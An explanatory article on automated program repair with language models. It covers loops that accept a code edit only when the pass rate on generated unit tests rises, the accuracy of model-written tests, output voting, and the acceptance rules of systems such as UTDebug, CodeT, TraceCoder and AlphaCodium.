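# Accepting a language model's code edits only when generated tests improve

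## What a gated repair loop does

In automated program repair, a machine instead of a programmer changes a faulty program until it works. Large language models now do much of this work in a loop. The model receives the program and an example of something it gets wrong, proposes an edit, and then receives the next example. After each edit, a gate compares how many tests the old and new versions pass. It keeps the new version only if that version passes more tests, and otherwise restores the old one. Often a language model also writes the tests, which may be wrong, so the gate can keep the worse version.

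Such checks matter more as people leave more of the coding to models. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, a post on Claude Code's own blog, Osmani (2026) reports that the team behind Anthropic's programming assistant has Claude write and review about 90% of its code. Osmani says loops in which the model checks its own work are what make further delegation possible.

### Specifications, tests and pass rates

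To call a program faulty, we need a specification to compare it with, which *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) defines as a set of expected behaviours. A specification can be a logical formula, a paragraph of English, or an unwritten requirement that the program not crash.

A unit test checks one small piece of the specified behaviour. In its simplest form, it pairs an input with an expected output, and the program passes if it returns that output when run on the input. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, set two conditions for a valid test. The specification must allow the input, and every correct program must return the expected output for it. If a task is to find any one of several equally short routes, two correct programs can return different routes, so no single expected output is valid.

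A suite is the set of tests on which the gate decides. The pass rate of a program *f* is the share of the suite that it passes:

*p*(*f*) = (number of tests on which *f* returns the expected output) / (number of tests in the suite)

The proxy pass rate is only a stand-in for correctness. A correct program gives the right answer on every allowed input, but a test suite checks only a handful of them. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but never prove that none remain, because there are far too many possible inputs for sampling to establish correctness.

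Researchers therefore need a better way to measure whether a repair loop works. One is a reference solution, a program known to be correct, which supplies the right output for any input. Another is a set of hidden tests, which are trusted tests that the loop never sees and that are used only to score the final program. SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, uses hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with two kinds of tests, both hidden from the model. Some fail until the bug is fixed, and others pass both before and after a good fix, so they catch edits that break something else. In the main experiments of Prasad and colleagues, the loop decides using three generated tests, while the final program is scored on about 107 hidden tests per problem in one of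 their datasets and 775 in another.

### The same loop with and without a gate

An ungated loop keeps every edit the model proposes. The loop gives the model a failing test, the model rewrites the program, and the next round starts from the new version, even if the edit made it worse.

A gated loop adds one comparison between the current program *f* and the edited program *f′*. The gate runs both on the same suite, keeps *f′* if *p*(*f′*) > *p*(*f*), and otherwise goes back to *f*. Prasad and colleagues call this step backtracking. The comparison covers the whole suite, including tests the model did not see when it wrote the edit, because an edit can easily pass the one test the model saw and make several others fail.

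The gate only filters the edits a model proposes. If the model never proposes a good one, the loop ends with the code it started with. Any benefit from the gate comes from rejecting bad edits and letting the model try again from sounder code.

### Two rounds by hand

Prasad and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that should return the next palindrome after a given whole number. A palindrome is a number that reads the same in both directions, such as 121. The faulty version adds one if the number is a multiple of ten, then counts down until it reaches a palindrome and returns it. It should count up, because the next palindrome is larger than the given number.

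Given the input 120, the function adds one, finds that 121 is a palindrome, and returns it. This is the right answer, so a test that pairs 120 with 121 passes and doesn't expose the bug. Given 123, the function counts down through 122 to 121 and returns that, though the right answer is 131. A test that pairs 123 with 131 therefore fails and exposes the bug. The function is correct on a multiple of ten only when the next number is a palindrome, although the paper describes it as safe on multiples of ten. From 240, for example, it steps up to 241, counts down, and returns 232 instead of 242.

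The faulty function passes one of those three tests, so its proxy pass rate is one in three. In the first round, the model receives the failing test for 123 and proposes an odd patch. If the number is not a multiple of ten, the patched function adds ten, subtracts the remainder on division by three, and adds one more. It then counts down as before. This takes 123 to 134 and back down to 131, so the test that prompted the edit now passes. But the patch also drops the step that added one to multiples of ten. The function now returns 111 for 120, and it still returns 232 for 240.

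The edit fixes one failing test but breaks a passing one, so the pass rate stays at one in three (the paper's figure prints 0%, which does not match the code beside it). Because a tie is not an improvement, the gate rejects the edit and restores the original function. In the second round, the model receives the failing test for 240 and proposes a much simpler approach, counting up from the next number until a palindrome appears. All three tests pass, so the gate keeps the edit.

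| Test | Original function | First edit (rejected) | Second edit (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 → 121 | 121, pass | 111, fail | 121, pass |
| 123 → 131 | 121, fail | 131, pass | 131, pass |
| 240 → 242 | 232, fail | 232, fail | 242, pass |
| Proxy pass rate | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

An ungated loop would have carried the first patch, including its pointless division by three, into the second round. A regression is behaviour that was correct before an edit and is wrong after it, and the first patch caused one for the input 120.

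### Why a model writes the tests

Most people with a faulty program do not have a good test suite. Writing tests by hand is slow, and Prasad and colleagues note that even the suites in published coding benchmarks tend to be small for that reason. A useful test needs an input on which this particular program goes wrong and a correct expected output. The inputs that expose a fault can change with every edit. A reference solution would provide the correct outputs, but someone who already has a correct program has little reason to repair a faulty one.

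The loop prompts a language model to generate each test's input and expected output. The model reads the specification, and usually the faulty program too, then picks an input that seems likely to cause trouble and predicts what a correct program would return. Nobody has checked this prediction, which serves as the test's expected output.

Programming agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, already write tests when their instructions only suggest it, but how often they do so varies widely by model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six leading models of late 2025 on 500 SWE-bench problems in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. The prompt advised the agents to test edge cases (unusual or extreme inputs) but let each model decide whether, when and how to test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files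 on 83.6% of the problems and GPT-5.2 on 2.4%, yet they solved nearly the same share, 74.4% and 71.8%. These agents had no gate, so they were free to ignore the test results. Their test files also contained more statements that print a value than statements that check a value against an expectation. A printed value can help a model understand a program, but it cannot count towards a pass rate, so a gate could not use much of the agents' testing as it stands.

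### Wrong tests and weak suites

Generated suites mislead a gate in two ways, and the cures are different.

A wrong test has an expected output that contradicts the specification, so a correct program fails it. When a correct program fails the suite, the result is a false alarm. Prasad and colleagues give two examples for the palindrome task: input 123 with expected output 121, and input 142 with expected output 141. The correct outputs are 131 and 151. The faulty function returns the same wrong answers, and the wording of the task may explain why. It asks for the "next smallest palindrome", which a hasty reader could take to mean the next one down. A model that misreads the phrase while writing the program may well misread it again while writing the test.

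A test suite is weak if some incorrect program passes all of its tests, and such a pass is called a false pass. A suite can be weak even if every test in it is correct. For example, the faulty palindrome function returns the right answer for 120 and 140, so it passes a suite made of those two tests, and the loop doesn't try to repair it.

If the two wrong tests and the two uninformative ones are combined into a single suite, the faulty function passes all four tests, while the correct function passes only two. If a model then proposed replacing the correct function with the faulty one, the pass rate would double and the gate would accept the edit.

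Adding more tests, or tests that catch more bugs, can strengthen a weak suite, but it doesn't correct a wrong test. Each generated test added could also have a wrong expected output.

Neither problem is unique to language models. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that experts had already screened, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. The auditors chose problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, they found about 82 flawed problems, roughly one in six of the 500. The most common flaw was tests that required details the description never mentioned. One suite imported a function by a particular name, so any solution that used another name failed before its behaviour was tested.

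OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks there at about 30%. Some tests checked too little, and others were wrong. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review done mostly by AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test expected two. A few tests that a model has just generated deserve at least as much suspicion as the benchmark's tests, which people wrote.

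### Earlier repair systems

The idea of searching for an edit that satisfies a test suite is much older than language models. Monperrus traces it to Markus Stumptner and Franz Wotawa, who repaired programs in a toy language in the mid-1990s. The best-known early system for real software is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. GenProg makes many variants of a faulty program by deleting statements, swapping them, or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each variant by a weighted count of the tests it passes, builds the next generation mostly from the high scorers, and stops when a variant passes every test. The paper reports repairs to ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines.

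They also saw why one failing test is not enough to guide a repair. Their example program should print the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it runs forever when the first number is zero. A variant that just prints the second number handles 0 and 55 correctly, but prints 1029 for 1071 and 1029, where the answer is 21. GenProg guards against this with additional tests that the original program already passes. Monperrus treats detecting the original bug and detecting new ones as separate jobs. A gate based only on the pass rate combines them in one number, which is why a newly passing test and a newly failing one could cancel out in the palindrome example.

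Those early systems used test suites written by people. Patches that passed the suite without being correct became a known problem, and *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) studied whether adding automatically generated tests would reduce it. In 2025, Prasad and colleagues combined test generation and repair in UTDebug, where language models write the tests and propose the edits, and the loop backtracks whenever the pass rate does not rise.

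### What a higher pass rate is worth

The gate raises the proxy pass rate, but its user wants a correct program. The rejected palindrome patch shows that a better program can fail to raise the pass rate even when every test is right. Of the 900 three-digit numbers, the original faulty function gives the right answer only for the multiples of ten from 100 to 190. The patch breaks all ten of those but gives the right answer for 742 others. It fails on every multiple of ten and rarely on other numbers. Two of the three inputs in the suite happened to be multiples of ten, so the pass rate did not rise despite the large improvement.

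This did no harm because the next round produced a correct function, but a user who stopped after one round would have kept the worse of two wrong programs, based on three valid tests. With the four-test suite of wrong and uninformative tests, the gate would have replaced a correct program with a wrong one. In other cases, such as the second round here, the pass rate and correctness rise together, and the gate works as intended. The practical question is when a higher proxy pass rate means a more correct program.

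## Generating tests that are good enough to decide on

A higher pass rate is good evidence of a better program only if the tests are good. A model can pick an input that exposes the bug but predict the wrong output for it, or predict the right output for an input that doesn't expose the bug, so researchers score the input and the predicted output separately.

### Attack rate and output accuracy

Prasad and colleagues ask a generator for one test per faulty program. Call the faulty program *f*, the reference solution *r*, and the generated test (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* the expected output. Over a collection of faulty programs, they compute three percentages:

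attack rate = 100 × (number of programs for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*x*)) / (number of programs)

output accuracy = 100 × (number of programs for which *y* = *r*(*x*)) / (number of programs)

joint score = 100 × (number of programs for which both hold) / (number of programs)

For the faulty palindrome function, the test that pairs 123 with 131 counts towards all three measures. Pairing 120 with 121 counts only towards output accuracy, and pairing 123 with 121 only towards the attack rate.

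The joint score measures how often a generator can give the model a true example of the bug. A gate can also use correct tests that the faulty code already passes, because they protect behaviour that already works. The faulty function passed the test for 120 from the start, and that test later caught the damage done by the first patch. Wrong tests only make the gate's decisions less reliable, so output accuracy matters more for deciding on edits than the joint score suggests.

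### The trade-off on nearly correct programs

Prasad and colleagues compared three ways of generating tests on 170 faulty programs that language models had written for short Python problems. Each program passed between 50% and 95% of its hidden tests, so the remaining bugs were mostly missed corner cases and small logic errors. For random tests, they gave the model only the task description. For prompted tests, they also gave it the program, told it that the program was incorrect, and asked for a test that the program would fail. The third method used UTGen, a generator they trained to write such tests.

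| Model and method | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UTGen | 42.0 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, random | 25.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 52.0 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, UTGen | 56.1 | 59.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o, random | 23.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

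Asking Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a failing test raised the attack rate by 13.5 points and lowered output accuracy by 16.5 points, so the joint score barely changed. According to Prasad and colleagues, this happens because the inputs most likely to expose a bug are unusual, and the right answer for an unusual input is harder to work out.

The prompt may also be part of the problem, because it requires a test that the program fails. If the model picks an input that the program handles correctly, it can only meet that requirement by giving a wrong expected output. The scores are consistent with this: among inputs that did not expose the bug, the expected output was right about 59% of the time for random tests and 43% for prompted ones. The faulty program returns the right answer on those inputs, so the model could have found it by tracing the code it was given.

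Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o avoided this trade-off. Prompting roughly doubled their attack rates and slightly raised their output accuracy. Even so, two out of three tests from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, failed on at least one of these two measures.

The best method also depends on how broken the program is. On 158 programs that failed every hidden test, almost any input exposed the bug, and random tests from Qwen2.5 7B had a joint score of 86.5, against 72.5 for UTGen and 53.9 for prompted tests. Targeted tests are worth using only once the obvious bugs are gone. A working repair loop will reach that stage after a round or two, so it may help to start with random tests and switch to targeted ones later.

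### Training a generator on planted bugs

UTGen's training examples come from programs whose correct behaviour is already known. Prasad and colleagues took about 48,000 Python tasks with solutions from a public dataset and turned them into examples in four steps.

1. The model writes two corrupted versions of each correct program.
2. For each corrupted version, the model makes five attempts at an input on which the correct and corrupted programs return different outputs. The researchers discard inputs on which the two agree.
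3. They run the correct program on the input and use its result as the expected output, so the model doesn't have to predict anything.
4. They show the model the finished test and have it explain why the output follows from the task description. The explanation goes into the example just before the output.

If the palindrome function were one of these tasks, the input 120 would be removed because the correct and faulty versions both return 121. The input 123 would be kept, with the expected output 131.

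The researchers then train the same model on these examples, about 30,000 for each small model and nearly 70,000 for Qwen2.5 32B. The prompt holds the task description and the corrupted program, and the model learns to produce the input, the reasoning and the output. After training, it has to predict outputs without a correct program to run. The examples are imperfect preparation for this because the model wrote their reasoning with the correct output already in view, which is easier than working out the output itself.

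Training brought the output accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B back to the level of random tests while keeping the higher attack rate. The trained 32B model slightly outscored GPT-4o. But 42% of the tests from the trained 7B model had a wrong output, so a suite of several such tests will often contain at least one wrong test.

*ATGen* (2025) instead trains the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct outputs and for tests that the faulty program fails. A second part of the system keeps producing faulty programs with harder bugs, so the generator doesn't run out of bugs to learn from.

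### Voting on the expected output

UTDebug, the repair loop of Prasad and colleagues, samples an input and then has the generator predict the output eight times, with fresh reasoning each time. The most common answer becomes the expected output if it has at least four of the eight votes. Otherwise, UTDebug discards the test and samples another, with up to nine attempts to fill a suite of three. The threshold in the paper's text is more than half of the votes, but its pseudocode accepts exactly half, so a wrong answer can become the expected output on a four-four split.

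Voting helps more when the wrong predictions differ from each other. Suppose each prediction has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and no two wrong predictions match. Then no wrong answer can get four votes, while the right answer gets them about 83% of the time. The loop would discard about one input in six, and every test it kept would be correct.

If all the wrong predictions give the same answer, some answer always reaches four votes, so UTDebug never discards a test. With ties broken at random, the winning answer is right only about 71% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake in 80% of its predictions, voting lowers accuracy from one in five for a single prediction to about one in thirty for the majority answer.

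A model can repeat the same mistake across samples. If it interprets "next smallest palindrome" as the next palindrome below the given number, it will probably do so in most of its eight attempts, and more samples won't fix that. A strong majority shows that the model is consistent, but this is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

The faulty program can also cause a shared mistake. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 faulty methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects, and for the repaired versions. One method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their characters match, but it returns false when Java stores them as different types. A model that saw the faulty code wrote a test expecting false.

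When the models saw faulty code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the repaired one, compared with 0.46% when they saw the repaired code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was 8.51% when the models saw repaired code and 2.98% when they saw faulty code. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from repaired code also tended to write the most tests that required the buggy behavior when given faulty code, so a stronger model may not be safer here.

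Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe what the method was meant to do, and removed the code from the prompt before asking for tests. The share of tests that treated the bug as correct behavior fell to 2.69%, and the share that exposed it rose to 4.50%. Most of the gain disappeared when the code stayed in the prompt alongside the description.

This seems to conflict with Prasad and colleagues' finding that it helps to show the generator the faulty program. But the settings differ, since their models, unlike the Java models, had a proper task description and knew that the program was faulty. Seeing the code may also help a model choose an input that triggers the bug, but make it more likely to predict the buggy output as the correct one. UTDebug leaves the faulty program in the prompt for all eight predictions. A loop could instead show the code while the model chooses an input,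 then remove it and ask the model to predict the output from the task description alone.

### Other sources of expected outputs

A person who knows what the program should do is the most reliable source of tests. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) think it unrealistic to expect users to supply tests for every problem, but users might still check a few. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests caught more faults when a model derived the expected outputs from a written description, but people still had to check those outputs. A user with five minutes would do well to check the tests that the program currently fails, since those will guide the next edit.

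CodeT uses agreement among many programs instead of a person. A model writes a large number of programs for the same task, and separately a large number of tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group then gets a score:

score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs pass the same three tests, for a score of 6. A third program, in a group by itself, passes four tests, for a score of 4. CodeT picks one of the first two programs, although the third has the highest pass rate.

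This also happens on real tasks. One task was to check whether all the numbers in a list were below a threshold. The 61 correct programs passed 218 of the generated tests, while 30 programs that got the boundary wrong passed 226. Counting passed tests alone would rank the wrong programs first, but CodeT ranked the correct group first. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, CodeT raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

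CodeT assumes that programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. This assumption fails when the samples share a misreading of the task. One task asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list, but its wording could also mean the sum of every value from the first to the last. Four programs that added every value outranked three correct ones. With a weaker model, Chen and colleagues found 53 problems out of 164 where the samples included a correct program but it wasn't ranked first. They attributed about 80% of these to the model not understanding the task.

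CodeT uses agreement between sampled programs and tests to pick a program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses this agreement to discard invalid tests, which is closer to what a gate needs, since a gate relies on a test suite. *DuET* (2026) predicts expected outputs in two ways, by running generated code and by having a model work through pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) step by step, and then takes a weighted vote over the results. The two methods should make somewhat different mistakes, as a useful vote requires, although both start from one model's interpretation of the same description.

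Even independent human programmers can agree on a wrong answer. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) took expected outputs from the majority of eight human-written programs accepted by AtCoder, a programming contest site, and used them to flag 729 other accepted programs as faulty. When they put the disputed outputs to a vote of 80 accepted programs, the majority output matched the flagged program's in 125 cases. Of those reversals, 123 came from a single contest problem, so eight programs were enough for the great majority of problems. Xie and colleagues also settled disputes with brute-force solutions, which are too slow for practical use but simple enough to get right. A repair loop could try the same on small inputs.

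The last source is the existing program. Older tools such as EvoSuite run a program on many inputs and record its outputs as the expected ones. This works well for behaviour that must not change, and nobody has to predict the outputs. But the current program passes every such test by construction, so the tests can't expose a bug it already has. A suite of only recorded outputs starts at a 100% pass rate, so no edit can improve it. If one of the recorded inputs triggers the bug, the suite will also count a correct repair as a failure.

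### Measuring the strength of a suite

Correct outputs don't make a suite strong, and programmers have two standard ways to estimate how many bugs it would catch.

Coverage is the share of a program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as true and false for a condition. Coverage reveals code that no test has run, but it doesn't show whether the expected outputs are right. A single test with the input 240 runs every statement of the faulty palindrome function. If the test wrongly expects 232, which is what the function returns, the suite has full statement coverage and a perfect pass rate despite the bug.

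Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of a program and plants one small bug in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. It then runs the suite on every copy, which testers call a mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails:

mutation score = (number of mutants caught) / (number of mutants)

Suppose we mutate the correct palindrome function so that it starts counting from the given number instead of the next one. The three tests from the worked example all pass, because their inputs (120, 123 and 240) are not palindromes. The mutant survives, which shows that the tests lack a palindrome as input. A test that expects 131 for the input 121 would catch it, because the mutant returns 121.

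A perfect score isn't always possible, because no test can catch a planted change that doesn't affect what the program does. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists these equivalent mutants among the limits of its results. Simple rule-made mutants may also be unlike the mistakes that models make. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) has a language model read the tests and then write mutants meant to pass them. A mutant that passes the original suite but fails a larger trusted one shows a real gap in the original suite.

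Mutation testing has to start from a program that passes the test suite, and a repair loop doesn't have one. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, point out that testers would first have to remove the failing tests, which are the ones that expose the bug. Coverage can still be measured on a faulty program, but across more than 100,000 tests from 11 models, suites with higher coverage of faulty code were hardly more likely to expose the bug.

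The results were better when the models wrote tests for correct code. Models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (where 1 is a perfect match), and the correlation for mutation score was equally strong. Among suites from the same model, both correlations were weak. The two measures can therefore help someone choose a test-writing model by comparing candidates on programs known to be correct, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular suite is strong enough to decide on an edit.

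### How well newer models write tests

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 173 faulty programs for contest problems, most of them of medium or high difficulty. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. Each model was told that the program was faulty and had to write one test for it. A separate program checked that the test's input obeyed the limits in the problem statement.

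| Model | Allowed input | Allowed input, right output | Allowed input that exposes the bug | Exposes the bug, right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6 | 69.4 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| Mean of 12 models | 86.4 | 78.1 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The last column corresponds to the joint score, on which GPT-4o reached 33.3. When these models found an exposing input, they also gave the right output 96% of the time. The figure works out to 61% for GPT-4o on the programs that Prasad and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ, but for the newer models the hard part is now finding the input.

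That helps a gate, because wrong outputs do it the most harm. But on average, 22% of the tests still had either a forbidden input or a wrong output. More than half of these had forbidden inputs, which a loop can easily filter out. Bansal and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5 mini, write input checkers from the problem statements, and the checkers were usable for 98.8% of the problems. After this filtering, about one test in ten would still be wrong on average, and about one in twenty of those written by Claude Opus 4.6.

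Models that are better at programming usually write better tests, so test quality should keep rising as models improve. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the ability to expose bugs does not scale with general coding ability, but their own results suggest that it does. Across the 12 models, the correlation between solving programming problems and writing a correct, bug-exposing test is about 0.80, and it is still 0.64 without the weakest model. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) found a correlation of 0.79 on ordinary Python functions. There are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote better tests than several models that solved more problems.

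In practice, the loop runs without information about whether a program is faulty. When the models had to determine this themselves before writing a test, their average success rate fell from 61.3% to 49.9%, mostly because they mistook faulty programs for correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell by less than five percentage points.

Generating tests for whole software projects is harder than for contest problems, because a test may have to set up several connected parts before it can check anything. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) evaluated GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on six complete Java projects. Simple prompting, with up to five rounds of error messages, beat four specialised tools, but its tests covered only 50% of lines and caught 34% of mutants. Nearly 20% of the generated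 tests did not compile, and almost 43% failed when run. The researchers removed the failing tests before measuring coverage, as is normal when the code is presumed correct. A repair loop can't discard failing tests this way, because some of them may reveal the bugs it is meant to fix. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

Generated tests look better when compared with human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected about 20 of 29 real Python bugs (69%), while the projects' existing tests detected about 5 (17.2%). The comparison somewhat favors generated tests, because bugs that human-written tests catch immediately are less likely to end up in a collection of historical bugs.

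In a stricter comparison, Xie and colleagues gave five coding agents the statement of a contest problem and one correct solution. The agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, could write and run code while building their test suites. The official tests caught 93.6% of the logic bugs in about 26,700 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2% with at most 50 inputs per problem, while the same number of random inputs caught about 83%.

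Agents can therefore choose inputs almost as well as the experts who write contest tests, at least when they have a correct program to study. The expected outputs in that experiment came from programs that people had written. In a repair loop, the agent would have to supply the expected outputs as well.

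## Choosing the rule that accepts or rejects an edit

Once the loop has a test suite, it needs a rule for accepting or rejecting each edit based on the results. UTDebug uses about the simplest rule possible, which Prasad and colleagues give in pseudocode.

### UTDebug line by line

With the usual settings of three tests and three rounds, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set the number of remaining rounds to three and take the faulty program as the current version.
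2. Build a suite of three tests for the current version, using the voting procedure to choose the expected outputs.
3. Run the current version on the suite, note its pass rate, and pick a failing test to show the model. If several tests fail, the pseudocode overwrites its choice each time, so the model gets the last one.
4. If no test fails, stop and return the current version.
5. Otherwise, give the model the program and the failing test, with the input, the actual output and the expected output, and ask for an edit.
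6. Run the edited program on the same three tests. If its pass rate is strictly higher, it becomes the current version. If not, throw it away.
7. Start the next round, or return the current version if no rounds remain.

With three tests, the pass rate can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so only a program that passes all three can replace one that passes two. A perfect score doesn't immediately end the loop, because the next round builds a new suite aimed at the new version. However, an edit accepted in the last round is never tested on a new suite.

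In step 4, disputed outputs can use up all nine of UTDebug's attempts to fill the suite, leaving fewer than three tests or none. An empty suite has no failing test, so the pseudocode returns the program as if it had passed. This is most likely on hard problems, where the model's predictions disagree most. A safer loop would report that it couldn't test the program.

In the text of their paper, Prasad and colleagues accept an edit only if it passes the previously failing test that the model was shown and also raises the pass rate on the whole suite. Their pseudocode requires only the higher pass rate, so it would also accept an edit that raises the rate by fixing other tests but still fails the one the model was shown.

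Suppose a program fails all three of its tests, and the test shown to the model has a wrong expected output. A correct edit passes the other two tests and fails that one. The pseudocode accepts the edit because the pass rate rises from zero to two thirds. The stricter rule, which also requires the edit to pass the test shown to the model, rejects it and every other correct edit for as long as that test stays in the suite. The extra requirement makes more sense when a person has checked the test.

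In *UTGenDebug*, the code released by Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the user has to switch on backtracking. Otherwise, the program accepts every edit. The example command sets three tests and four turns, because the first turn only scores the starting program. The instructions don't specify which of the two acceptance conditions the backtracking option applies, so anyone reproducing the paper's results will need to check the script.

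### When the loop replaces its tests

The pseudocode builds a test suite only when a variable called acceptEdit is true. As printed, it sets the variable to true at the start and never changes it, so a literal implementation would write new tests every round. The paper's text also describes generating tests in each round. The condition alone would suggest that the loop writes new tests after accepting an edit and keeps the old ones after rejecting one.

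Keeping the suite after a rejection takes much less compute than generating a new one, and it lets the loop compare several edits on the same tests. But any wrong test also stays, and the model may use all its remaining rounds trying to produce the wrong expected output. A reasonable compromise is to keep the suite after one rejection and replace the failing test after two.

Replacing the suite after an accepted edit creates a different problem, because a later edit can undo a gain that only a discarded test covered. For example, a version of the palindrome function might count up from the given number instead of the next one, and also fail on four-digit numbers. The first suite contains the test with input 121 and expected output 131. The model fixes the starting point, the pass rate rises, and the gate keeps the edit.

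In the next suite, the inputs 1000, 130 and 240 should return 1001, 131 and 242. The model rewrites the function to handle four digits but again starts counting from the given number. None of the test inputs is a palindrome, so all three tests pass and the gate accepts the edit, even though the function once more returns 121 for 121.

The loop could avoid this by keeping its old tests and adding three new ones each round. Rerunning an old test needs no model call, so it adds little compute. But wrong tests would also accumulate, and how much harm they do depends on the acceptance rule.

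### TraceCoder's rollback

UTDebug keeps one current version, which is both the program it would return and the program it edits next. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks these two separately. Each repair attempt takes three model calls. In the first, the model adds print statements to show what the program does as it runs. In the second, it reads the log and writes a repair plan, and in the third, it edits the code. The tests come from the benchmark, so TraceCoder avoids the wrong outputs that a test generator can produce.

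TraceCoder stores the best version so far, the number of tests that version passed, the number the previous attempt passed, and a stagnation counter. In the pseudocode, it compares the number of tests each new attempt passes with the best version's number.

- If the new score is higher, the new version becomes the best version, the next edit starts from it, and the counter returns to zero.
- If the scores are equal, the best version stays as it was, but the next edit starts from the new version. The counter goes up by one.
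- If the new score is lower than both the best score and the previous attempt's score, the next edit starts from the best version. The counter goes up by one.
- If the new score is lower than the best score but no lower than the previous attempt's score, the next edit starts from the new version. The counter goes up by one.

The last case looks harmless, but it has an odd effect after a rollback. Here is a made-up run with ten tests, where the starting version A passes six:

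| Attempt | Edited from | Tests passed | Next edit starts from | Best version | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 6 | B | A | 1 |
| C | B | 4 | A | A | 2 |
| D | A | 5 | D | A | 3 |
| E | D | 8 | E | E | 0 |

Version D is worse than A, but the loop continues from D because the previous attempt, C, was even worse. A bad attempt thus makes the next one easier to accept. This worked out well in this run, but it could equally have led the loop further from a good program.

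In their text, Huang and colleagues describe a simpler rule, where the loop returns to the best version after any attempt that fails to improve on the best score. Under that rule, C and E would both have started from A. The two rules produce different searches, so anyone who rebuilds TraceCoder has to choose between them, and it would be worth trying both.

Continuing from a tie is less risky if the loop returns the stored best version at the end. The search can then try odd intermediate programs without losing the best one. Continuing from a tie also helps in the common case where a repair needs two changes and the first has no effect on the score.

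UTDebug could not copy this directly because it writes a new suite after each accepted edit, and a score of two out of three on one suite can't be reliably compared with the same score on another. To keep a best version, it would have to rerun the old and new programs on the same tests.

### AlphaCodium's test anchors

A gate can also treat some tests as more important than others. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman, 2024) covers programming-contest problems, which come with a few example tests known to be correct. AlphaCodium has a model write six to eight more tests, then review and rewrite them with corrections, but some are still wrong.

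When the program fails a generated test, either one could be at fault. Ridnik and colleagues found that asking the model which of them is wrong often produced a false answer. They use this procedure instead:

1. Repair the program until it passes the public tests, and make every public test it passes an anchor.
2. Take the generated tests one at a time, starting with the easiest.
3. If the program passes a test, make that test an anchor too.
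4. If the program fails the test, assume that the program is at fault and ask for a repair. Accept the repair only if the new program passes every anchor.

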